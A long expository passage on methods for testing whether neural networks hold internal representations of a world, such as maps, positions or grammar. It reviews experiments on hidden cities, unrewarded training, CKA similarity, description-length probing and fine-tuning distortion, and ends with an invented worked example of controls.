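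Another experiment used 19 simple functions with random code names. The model saw only pairs of inputs and outputs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. It could then write definitions for most of the simpler functions and often work backwards from an output to an input. Treutlein and colleagues compared these answers with those the model gave for the other code names, so a general tendency to guess common functions can't explain them.

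The researchers suggest two reasons why the model's ability to work backwards may not violate the reversal curse, even though it appears to. First, a function follows a rule, whereas the link between an invented person and an invented film is arbitrary. Second, the model already knew how to invert common functions, so it only had to learn which function the name stood for.

A similar explanation might account for the hidden cities. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes thousands of distances easier to predict than memorising each one, and the model can then do anything with City 50337 that it can do with Paris. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had no similar help, because the 200 test facts could not be linked to anything the networks had already learned about.

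Lampinen and colleagues discuss similar evidence from other studies. For example, a model trained on one text saying that a company makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and on another saying that Pangolin answers in German, will sometimes answer in German when it plays the company's chatbot. They reply that association may be enough to produce this behaviour and that success rates are usually low. In their own experiments, networks trained on facts about categories could often fill in missing facts by association, even without retrieval, because similar things share properties. If most birds in the data have wings, the network can guess that eagles do. Removing those cues lowered performance.

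Association is a less convincing explanation of the hidden cities, because the model had to combine many noisy distances before it had anything to associate with France. But Treutlein and colleagues also call the ability unreliable. The models had trouble with more complex functions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four kinds of task that both were given. Both models are now old, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists similar later findings, such as models that can describe behaviour they learned only from examples.

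One comparison reverses the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt than when they trained it on the examples. The comparison was uneven because training used thousands of examples and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing. Still, information in the prompt helps only if the model can use it, and combining 200 distances in one step is much harder than reversing a sentence.

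### Does practice without rewards test the same thing?

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (January 2026), Xiong, Zhou and colleagues claim to have found latent learning in language models. They adapted a common method for training models to solve maths problems. Normally, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In an unrewarded phase, the researchers skipped the check and treated all the answers as equally good, so the model trained on its own output. The table shows average scores on six maths tests, in per cent.

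| Model | At the start | After unrewarded phase | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The models improved without rewards, and those that started with the unrewarded phase ended slightly ahead. That advantage is fragile, though. For Qwen 1.5B, it was 3.1 percentage points, of which 2.5 came from five more right answers on two competition sets with 30 and 40 questions. The researchers also reported each model's best average score on the tests, which favours lucky results. When they trained models to operate computer and phone screens, the unrewarded phase helped the smaller model a great deal but often left the larger one slightly worse.

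More importantly, the study measures whether a skill can improve without feedback, not whether a specific fact learned for one purpose becomes available for another. The models practised maths and then took maths tests. They learned only from questions and their own answers, so they met nothing like a new maze.

A simpler explanation of the gains is that the models could already solve many of the problems and became more consistent. Llama 8B's large improvement fits this explanation, since the model started from a very low score. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that their method should help, but it assumes most of what needs explaining, which is that the words the model favours more than its starting version did are generally the more useful ones.

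### One map, seven tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the cleanest separation of skills from facts. Park trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number as its name, and the networks never received coordinates. A typical training example was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The skill is calculating a distance, and the facts are the cities' positions, which the network has to infer and store in its weights.

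Park used seven tasks and first trained networks on one task at a time. He then plotted the representations of all the cities. The arrangements looked quite different, although every task used the same map:

| Task | What the network must calculate | Typical arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Arcs |
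| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | A sheet |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Total length of an outline | Often a sheet |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | None (training failed) |

A linear readout could recover the coordinates well from every network except the crossing network. Someone who relied on readouts alone would have missed how differently the six networks stored the map.

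### How to compare two maps

Park measured these differences with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method Kornblith and colleagues published in 2019. CKA takes the same set of cities as inputs to two networks and compares how each network arranges them relative to one another. Comparing the activations number by number would be pointless because the two networks have no common axes.

For each network, the experimenter records the activations for every city and subtracts the average. For every pair of cities i and j, the experimenter then multiplies their activations together element by element and adds up the results. The total is positive if the two cities lie on the same side of the centre and negative if they lie on opposite sides. This gives a table K for one network and a table L for the other. Then

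CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each city paired with itself. The score is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose one network represents three cities from west to east as −1, 0 and 1. A second network that uses 10, 0 and −10 flips and enlarges the map but keeps the relative distances between cities, so its CKA with the first is 1. A third network that uses 1, −2 and 1 puts the two outer cities together and the middle one far away, and its CKA with the first is 0.

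A high score is weaker evidence when there are few cities. With only three, a network that placed them all equally far apart would score 0.71 against the first, even though its arrangement contains no information about the map. With the roughly 4,500 cities in Park's comparison, a random arrangement would score close to 0.

CKA ignores rotation and overall size, but it changes if a network stretches the map in one direction or adds unrelated information. Two networks can therefore both contain accurate coordinates and still have a low CKA. Park found values as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, and networks trained on distance tended to be the least similar to the others.

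Training on several tasks made the networks' internal representations much more similar, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Park compared pairs of networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on compass and perimeter. When each network had trained on two or three tasks, CKA averaged about 0.85 in the later layers. Training on several tasks also raised CKA between networks that had trained on the same tasks from different random starting points.

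Park presents this as partial support for an idea from Huh and colleagues (2024), that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. The distances between cities already fix the entire map, apart from its orientation and whether it is mirrored, so the need for more detailed information can't be the whole explanation. The extra tasks seem to have changed the form in which the networks stored the map. The effect could also come from additional data, because each task came with a million different examples, and a network trained on two tasks saw twice as many as a network trained on one. Training a network on two million distance questions would show how much of the effect comes from the variety of tasks.

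Training on extra tasks can also help a network learn a skill. No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but networks did learn it when Park paired it with any other task. He suggests that the other task led the network to work out where the cities were, and that it could then use those locations to calculate crossings.

### Adding a hundred cities

Park then trained one network on all seven tasks. It learned all of them, and its representations formed a recognisable world map. Next he invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis. He taught the network about them through a single task, using 100,000 questions that each involved at least one Atlantis city. He mixed in a smaller number of old questions so the network would not forget its other tasks.

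The network already had all seven skills and could apply them to thousands of cities. It lacked only the new cities' positions. If the network kept each position in one place that all its tasks used, any task that revealed the positions should have improved all the others.

Park scored improvement from 0, meaning no better than before the new training, to 1, meaning as good as on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers he used

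improvement = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

If the error fell from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities was 10, the improvement would be 0.5.

Training on angles improved performance on Atlantis cities across all the other tasks, while training on distances improved performance only on distances. The distance questions provided enough information to locate the new cities, since distances to three known cities are generally sufficient and the network saw each Atlantis city about a thousand times or more. The network learned to answer distance questions about these cities, but not in a way that let it use their positions in other tasks.

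Angle training is therefore evidence against a broad version of Lampinen and colleagues' claim, because it shows that a network can learn a fact through one task and use it for six others without seeing the original examples again. But the distance results show that a network can fail to do this even when it has a shared map and all the necessary skills.

Distance was also harmful in mixtures. Park trained the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks and checked whether each pair did as well on any task as the better of its two members had done alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse. Adding distance questions to a useful task could leave the network worse at using the new cities than training on that task alone.

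Park fitted a readout to the coordinates of ordinary cities and applied it to the Atlantis cities. The readout's errors were nearly ten times as large when the new training had included distance as when it had not. The network must have stored something about the new cities' positions, since it could answer distance questions about them, but the errors suggest it hadn't put them on the map it used for the other cities. When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the network placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so its location didn't cause the errors. A network with about four times as many weights showed the same pattern.

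Tasks whose single-task networks had a high CKA also tended to share new cities better. Park calls tasks with low similarity "divergent" and proposes that training on them changes parts of the network that the other tasks don't use. But the correlation is noisy, and distance is the only clearly divergent task of the seven, so some other peculiarity of that task could explain both results. Park says that the link is a correlation and that he has not found the mechanism.

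Park's network had a good map and used it for seven tasks, yet further training on distances bypassed it. The fine-tuning queries of Vafa and colleagues can't rule out that a network has a good map which further training fails to use.

Training on distances and directions gave GPT-3.5 the information it needed to answer questions about food, which seems to conflict with the distance result from Park's network. GPT-3.5 is far larger, but the hidden places also differed. City 50337 was a new name for a city already represented in GPT-3.5, while Atlantis was new to Park's network. An experimenter could test whether this difference matters by giving Park's network a new number for an existing city and training it on distances alone. If the network then used the new number correctly in the other six tasks, linking a name to an existing entry would be easier than creating a new entry that every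 task can use. If it still failed, the explanation would have to lie in the distance task or the size of the network.

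## When does the query task give a misleading answer?

Park's network had a map of thousands of cities that it used for seven tasks, but after it learned about new cities through distance questions, it couldn't use their positions for any other task. An experimenter who had taught it new cities only through distance questions might have concluded that it had no shared map. That would have been a false negative, because the network had the structure despite its bad score. A false positive occurs when the network scores well and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it learned the structure from the source task.

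Some errors arise only in particular tests. The input may not determine the answer, as with the planets' masses, the network may encode information differently from one sample to the next, or an edit may change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Other errors can affect almost any query, because nearly every query involves some further training.

### Structure that the query itself teaches

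Suppose an experimenter trains a network on legal moves, fine-tunes it on a million walks labelled "odd" or "even", and finds that it labels new walks correctly. An untrained network might do just as well, since a million examples could teach it to count moves from scratch. With only ten examples, both networks might fail. The experimenter should therefore fine-tune both on 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples and compare their learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of examples. A network that already tracks the position should need far fewer examples than an untrained one.

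Readouts have the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns a readout's whole learning curve into a single number. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a set of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a readout that gives the right label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15.

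Bob doesn't start with a trained readout, so the two agree in advance on its design and training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels at full cost. Both then train the same readout on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the description length:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

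Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the readout trained on the first i blocks.

For example, suppose we train readouts of two layers, X and Y, on walks labeled "odd" or "even". The readouts are equally accurate when trained on all 32 walks, but the readout of X learns sooner.

| Labels sent | Readout trained on | X: probability of right label | X: bits | Y: probability of right label | Y: bits |
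|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nothing | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| 17–32 | 16 labels | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 5.2 |
| Total | | | 6.1 | | 19.0 |

Sending the labels without a readout would take 32 bits. Final accuracy would not distinguish the two layers, but Y takes about three times as many bits as X.

Voita and Titov applied this to the language network ELMo and to Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag.

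| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy (%) | Random tags, accuracy (%) | Real tags, thousands of bits | Random tags, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

For the word embeddings, the readout was more accurate on the random tags, which it could only memorise, than on the real ones. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, because memorising the random ones took many more examples. Voita and Titov tried ten readout designs on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

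Measuring description length instead of error rate made less difference in a comparison of ELMo with a version whose weights above the word embeddings were random. Over seven language tasks, the first layer's description length was 1.3 to 1.9 times as long in the random version. Its error rate was also 1.2 to 2 times as high, so comparing error rates would have led to much the same conclusion. An untrained baseline is still necessary, because a short description length doesn't show whether training or architecture made the labels easy to learn.

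### Queries with an easier solution

Network B scored 77% on the odd-or-even query without distinguishing positions 2, 3 and 4. An experimenter can prevent such misleading scores by choosing test inputs on which the coarser description doesn't help. If every test walk ends at 2, 3 or 4, and half of them end at 3, a network that represents only "middle" will score 50%. The same approach works for any shortcut the experimenter can identify. In Othello, for example, a fair test would compare only boards with the same squares occupied.

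A balanced test shows whether a network can do without the shortcut, but not which solution it will adopt when the examples allow both. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language network similar to BERT, on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, so the network could learn either one. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and had "the" before "a" (the surface rule), while every sentence labelled 0 had neither. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers.

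The Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) pairs four grammatical features with five surface features, such as a sentence's length or whether it is in title case. The score is the correlation between the network's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the network always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither.

A low score would mean little if the network couldn't learn the grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each network on every feature separately, with no other feature that predicted the label, and if it failed on a feature, they discarded its results from the ambiguous examples for that feature. They also replaced a small share of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule, to see how much evidence it would take to change the outcome.

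| Words in the source task's text | Share of clarifying examples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

Most networks passed most of the separate tests, even those trained on little text. But when the examples were all ambiguous, every network except the one trained on the most text mainly followed the surface rules. These networks could learn from the grammatical features, but used them to label new cases only when something in the examples favoured doing so. An ordinary query might therefore have wrongly suggested that they lacked those features. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports a similar pattern in small language models, which nearly always scored above 0.9 on the separate tests and lower on the ambiguous ones.

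The separate tests can mislead too, because fine-tuning on thousands of examples may itself have taught the networks some of the simpler features. Warstadt and colleagues prevented the networks from succeeding by memorising sentence patterns, by making the test sentences from different templates, but didn't fine-tune an untrained network for comparison.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for the surface rules in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They propose that whether a network uses a feature depends on how easily a readout can extract it after the source task and how strongly the new examples favour it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models that learn from rewards. If so, a network could represent the walker's position well and still fail a query because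 another feature of the input was easier to extract.

The same design can be applied to the walker. An experimenter could choose training walks so that every walk to an odd position ends with "stay" and every walk to an even position ends with "left" or "right". The test walks would reverse this pairing. A network that extends the labels by position would score 1, and one that extends them by the last move would score −1. For the separate tests, the experimenter would train on whether the position is odd or even, with the last moves balanced, and on the last move, with the positions balanced.

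The result depends on which alternative the experimenter chooses. Suppose the training walks end only at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, labelled "odd", "even", "even" and "odd". These labels fit both "odd or even" and "at an end or not", but the two rules give different answers for position 3. Both rules are functions of the position, so a network that represented the position perfectly could learn either.

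### Faster learning with nothing in common

A trained network that does better on the query task than an untrained one may know the state, or training may have given it a more general head start. Yu and Guth (2026) demonstrate an extreme case in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*. They gave each of 50,000 small photographs a random label, trained an image network until it had memorised them all, then gave the photographs new random labels and trained the network again. The old labels contained no information about the new ones, but after a warm-up of about five passes through the data, each further pass on the old labels reduced the training needed on the new ones by about one pass.

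The saving was about the same when the two tasks used different photographs. Training on images of random coloured pixels also helped. For a range of short training runs, a pass through the random pixels saved more than one pass on the photographs. The benefit was weaker but persisted when every pass used new random pixels, so that the network never saw an image twice and its accuracy stayed at chance.

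Part of the benefit came from the size of the weights. During training on random labels, the last layer's weights grew to about 24 times their original size, and larger weights can speed up later training when the learning rate is fixed. When Yu and Guth shrank that layer back to its original scale, its contribution disappeared. The earlier layers' weights grew by only 14%, and their contribution remained after the same rescaling, so that contribution must have come from the pattern of the weights. Yu and Guth traced some of it to which weights tended to vary together.

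The experiment used one network design and one set of photographs, and measured only how fast the network memorised. Random labels follow no rule that could extend to new images, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. But many queries stop training after a fixed number of steps, so a network may score higher only because it learns faster. Vafa and colleagues' networks answered all three questions about the Othello board better after training on moves, but comparing them with untrained networks doesn't show how much of that gain came from knowledge of the board.

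A better comparison would include a network of the same design trained on the same inputs with meaningless targets, such as a random label for every game. The labels must stay fixed throughout training, because when Yu and Guth drew new ones after every pass, the network later learned more slowly than one that started from scratch. Such a network would be an unfairly weak baseline, and almost any source task would look useful beside it.

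### Features that fine-tuning distorts

Fine-tuning can also make good features look bad. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how with a network so simple that one can follow every step. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, combines them into one feature, and multiplies the feature by an output weight v:

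output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the right answer to the query is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the source task has left b₁ and b₂ at 1. The feature is then perfect, and the network only needs v = 2. But v starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every example of the query.

Training a readout keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed. It reaches v = 2 from the examples, and the output is correct for every input, including those where x₂ is not 0. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, but b₂ stays fixed because x₂ is 0 in every example. With very small steps, each change in v is proportional to b₁ and each change in b₁ is proportional to v, which keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at about b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The network then fits every example, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

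Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks, then compare the methods on photographs, drawings and satellite images. They train on one kind of image and test on both that kind and a different kind, across ten such changes.

| Method | Same kind of image (%) | Different kind of image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Readout of the frozen network | 82.9 | 66.2 |
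| Readout first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The largest gap came from training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the readout 79.7%. Stopping the fine-tuning at the best moment for the new images didn't close the average gap, but fitting a readout before fine-tuning did. The output weights then start close to the right values, so the earlier layers change less. In the simple network, v would start at 2 and nothing would change.

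The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the measurements of the mechanism. In the simple network, fine-tuning changes the feature only along the direction that the examples cover. In a real network trained to recognise animals, it moved the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The features of familiar kinds moved more, as predicted, but only slightly. Full fine-tuning also beat the readout when the new images closely resembled the training images, and could do so when the original features were poor.

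This damage, which Internò and colleagues suspected in the orbit network, matters for fine-tuning queries because they depend on extrapolation. An experimenter can check for it by training a readout and fully fine-tuning the network on the same labels. If the readout does much better than fine-tuning, and a readout from an untrained network fails, then the trained network held usable information that fine-tuning didn't preserve or didn't use.

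### Examples that are too much alike

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also affect how a network handles unrelated inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned language models. The researchers taught 20 of them false facts, on subjects such as baking cakes, and took the other 13 from earlier studies. They ran each model on the first few words of random web text and compared its activations with those of the same model before fine-tuning. The average difference contained information about the fine-tuning subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added more of this difference to the cake model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking.

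Misleading answers may come from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant shift because every fine-tuning example shares the same subject. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift, but sometimes made the model learn what it was meant to learn less well.

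The study didn't test any query tasks, so its relevance to false negatives is a conjecture. But many queries use very similar examples. If every labelled orbit has the same sun, fine-tuning might add a shift that works for that sun but makes the answers worse for others. An experimenter can reduce this risk by varying the examples and mixing in some of the source task, as Park did when he trained his network on new cities. It also helps to retest the network on the source task after the query. If it can no longer predict legal moves, it has lost some of what it learned, so its answers to the query are poor evidence of what it represented before.

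### Networks that disagree

Two training runs on the same source task can give different results on the same query. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to put nine coloured shapes into four buckets according to an unknown rule. The only feedback was whether the game accepted each move. They trained five networks on one rule, then trained each of them three times on a second rule, and compared the number of moves these networks needed with the number needed by networks learning the second rule from scratch.

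When the researchers gave the networks the board as a grid with a separate layer for each colour and shape, the results depended heavily on which of the five networks they started from. For one rule about the order of the buckets, earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes did serious harm. In several cases, networks that had already learned this rule took longer to relearn it than new networks took to learn it. When the researchers instead gave the networks a list of pieces, each with its own colour, shape and position, the results for pairs of simple rules were much more consistent.

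Even then, shared structure didn't always help. One target rule combined a rule about colours with a rule about the order of the buckets. Networks that received lists and had first learned the bucket rule needed more than 1.7 times as many moves as networks that started from scratch, although they had already learned half of the target. Some pairs of rules with little in common gave a small benefit in networks that received grids. Learning speed alone is therefore a poor measure of whether two tasks use the same structure.

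Mathew and colleagues point out that their 15 runs for each pair of rules aren't independent, because they come from only five starting networks. Similarly, when the inductive bias probe fine-tunes one network on 100 small datasets, it measures that network precisely but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. The experimenter has to train several source networks and report the result for each, since an average could hide that some pass and others fail.

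### Why one query is not enough

Even a query free of all these errors tests only some distinctions. The walker's five positions form ten pairs. "Odd or even?" has different answers for the two positions in six of these pairs, and no yes-or-no question can distinguish more. The other four pairs are 1 and 3, 1 and 5, 3 and 5, and 2 and 4. Adding "left of the middle or not?" distinguishes all of these except 3 and 5. Distinguishing all ten pairs takes at least three yes-or-no questions, because two questions have only four possible combinations of answers and there are five positions.

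Asking the network to name the position would separate all five at once. But the examples would then give the network the states the experimenter is testing for, and with enough examples an untrained network could learn them too. One way to avoid this is to use random labels. A random binary label for each position separates any given pair half the time, so ten random labellings would all fail to separate a given pair with a probability of 1/1,024. The chance of missing any of the ten pairs of positions is at most about 1%. In this sense, the inductive bias probe is already a large family of queries. Its weakness is that most random functions of a complex state, such as an Othello board, are unlike any question someone would want to ask.

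Results can also differ sharply between queries that seem equally reasonable. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, most networks followed the grammatical rule when the alternative was a rule based on sentence length, even without any examples that distinguished the two, but they strongly favoured the surface rule when it was based on title case. A researcher who tested only one of these pairs could have concluded that the networks prefer grammatical rules or that they prefer surface rules, depending on the pair.

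This freedom makes it important to choose the family before seeing any results. For the walker, an experimenter might first list the descriptions a network could plausibly be using, such as the full position, the legal moves, the last move and the number of moves so far. For each description other than the position, the family needs at least one query on which that description and the position would give different scores. It should also include a query that can be answered from the legal moves alone, to confirm that the method works, and one for which the position is useless, to measure any general head start.

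The experimenter also has to fix the number of examples, the learning rate and the layer in advance, or choose them using queries that don't count towards the result. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting them until the network passes, or to stop at the first setting where it fails. Writing down beforehand the score each description predicts makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. The experimenter should report every query in the family, including those that seem uninformative afterwards.

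### Matching the controls to the errors

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| The query's own training teaches the structure | Compare learning curves or description lengths with an untrained network |
| A coarsening or shortcut is enough | Test on inputs where the shortcut scores no better than chance |
| Source training gives a general head start | Compare with a network trained on the same inputs with fixed random labels |
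| The network has the feature but extends labels by another | Train on ambiguous examples, test each feature separately, then add a few clarifying examples |
| Fine-tuning distorts good features | Give a readout the same labels, or fit a readout before fine-tuning |
| Uniform examples add a bias | Vary the examples, mix in the source task and retest the source task afterwards |
| Source networks differ | Train several and report each one |
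| The query ignores some distinctions | Choose a family of queries that covers every pair of states |

This invented example shows how these controls work together. An experimenter trains five networks until each predicts the walker's legal moves perfectly. Using the same 200 examples for both methods, she queries each network's last layer with a small nonlinear readout and separately fine-tunes the whole network. The test sets are balanced, so guessing scores 50%. Scores are percentages, and each baseline column gives the higher of the two methods' scores.

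| Query | Untrained | Trained on random labels | Legal moves, readout (range) | Legal moves, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an end or not? | 64 | 68 | 99 (98–99) | 98 |
| Odd or even, among 2, 3 and 4? | 51 | 52 | 90 (88–92) | 63 |
| 2 or 4? | 58 | 60 | 93 (77–97) | 79 |
| Was the fifth move "stay"? | 61 | 72 | 60 (58–62) | 71 |

**At an end or not?** Both methods work on this query, and training on legal moves clearly helped. But Network B would also pass, so this row gives no evidence that the networks distinguish the three middle positions.

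When the query was whether a position among 2, 3 and 4 was odd or even, the readout scored 90%. A layer that held only the legal moves would score 50%, so the last layer separates position 3 from its neighbours. Full fine-tuning scored only 63% with the same labels, so without the readout the experimenter would probably have recorded a failure. She could now fit a readout first and then fine-tune the whole network. If the score stayed near 90%, the earlier low score probably came from starting with random output weights.

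The previous query has the same answer for positions 2 and 4, so a separate query has to test whether the networks distinguish them. Four of the five networks separate the two positions well, scoring 97%, but the fifth scored 77%, which brings the average down to 93%. Five networks are too few to say how often training produces such an exception.

Knowing the walker's final position barely helps answer the query "Was the fifth move 'stay'?" The fine-tuned networks beat the untrained one by ten points on this query, but so did the network trained on random labels. Their advantage therefore comes from training in general rather than from learning the task. In the other rows, training on random labels improved the score by only one to four points, which is far too little to explain the readout's success.

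The three queries about position and the legal moves, which distinguish position 1 from position 5, together cover all ten pairs of positions. The scores are good evidence that the last layer of at least four of the networks holds the full position. If the experimenter also runs the ambiguous test, in which every training walk to an odd position ends with "stay", the average score is −0.6, but it rises to 0.7 when 1% of the examples contradict the last-move rule. These networks hold the position but extend the labels to new walks by the last move unless the examples contradict that rule. A single fine-tuning query could therefore have suggested either that the networks hold the position or that they don't, depending on which walks were in the training set.
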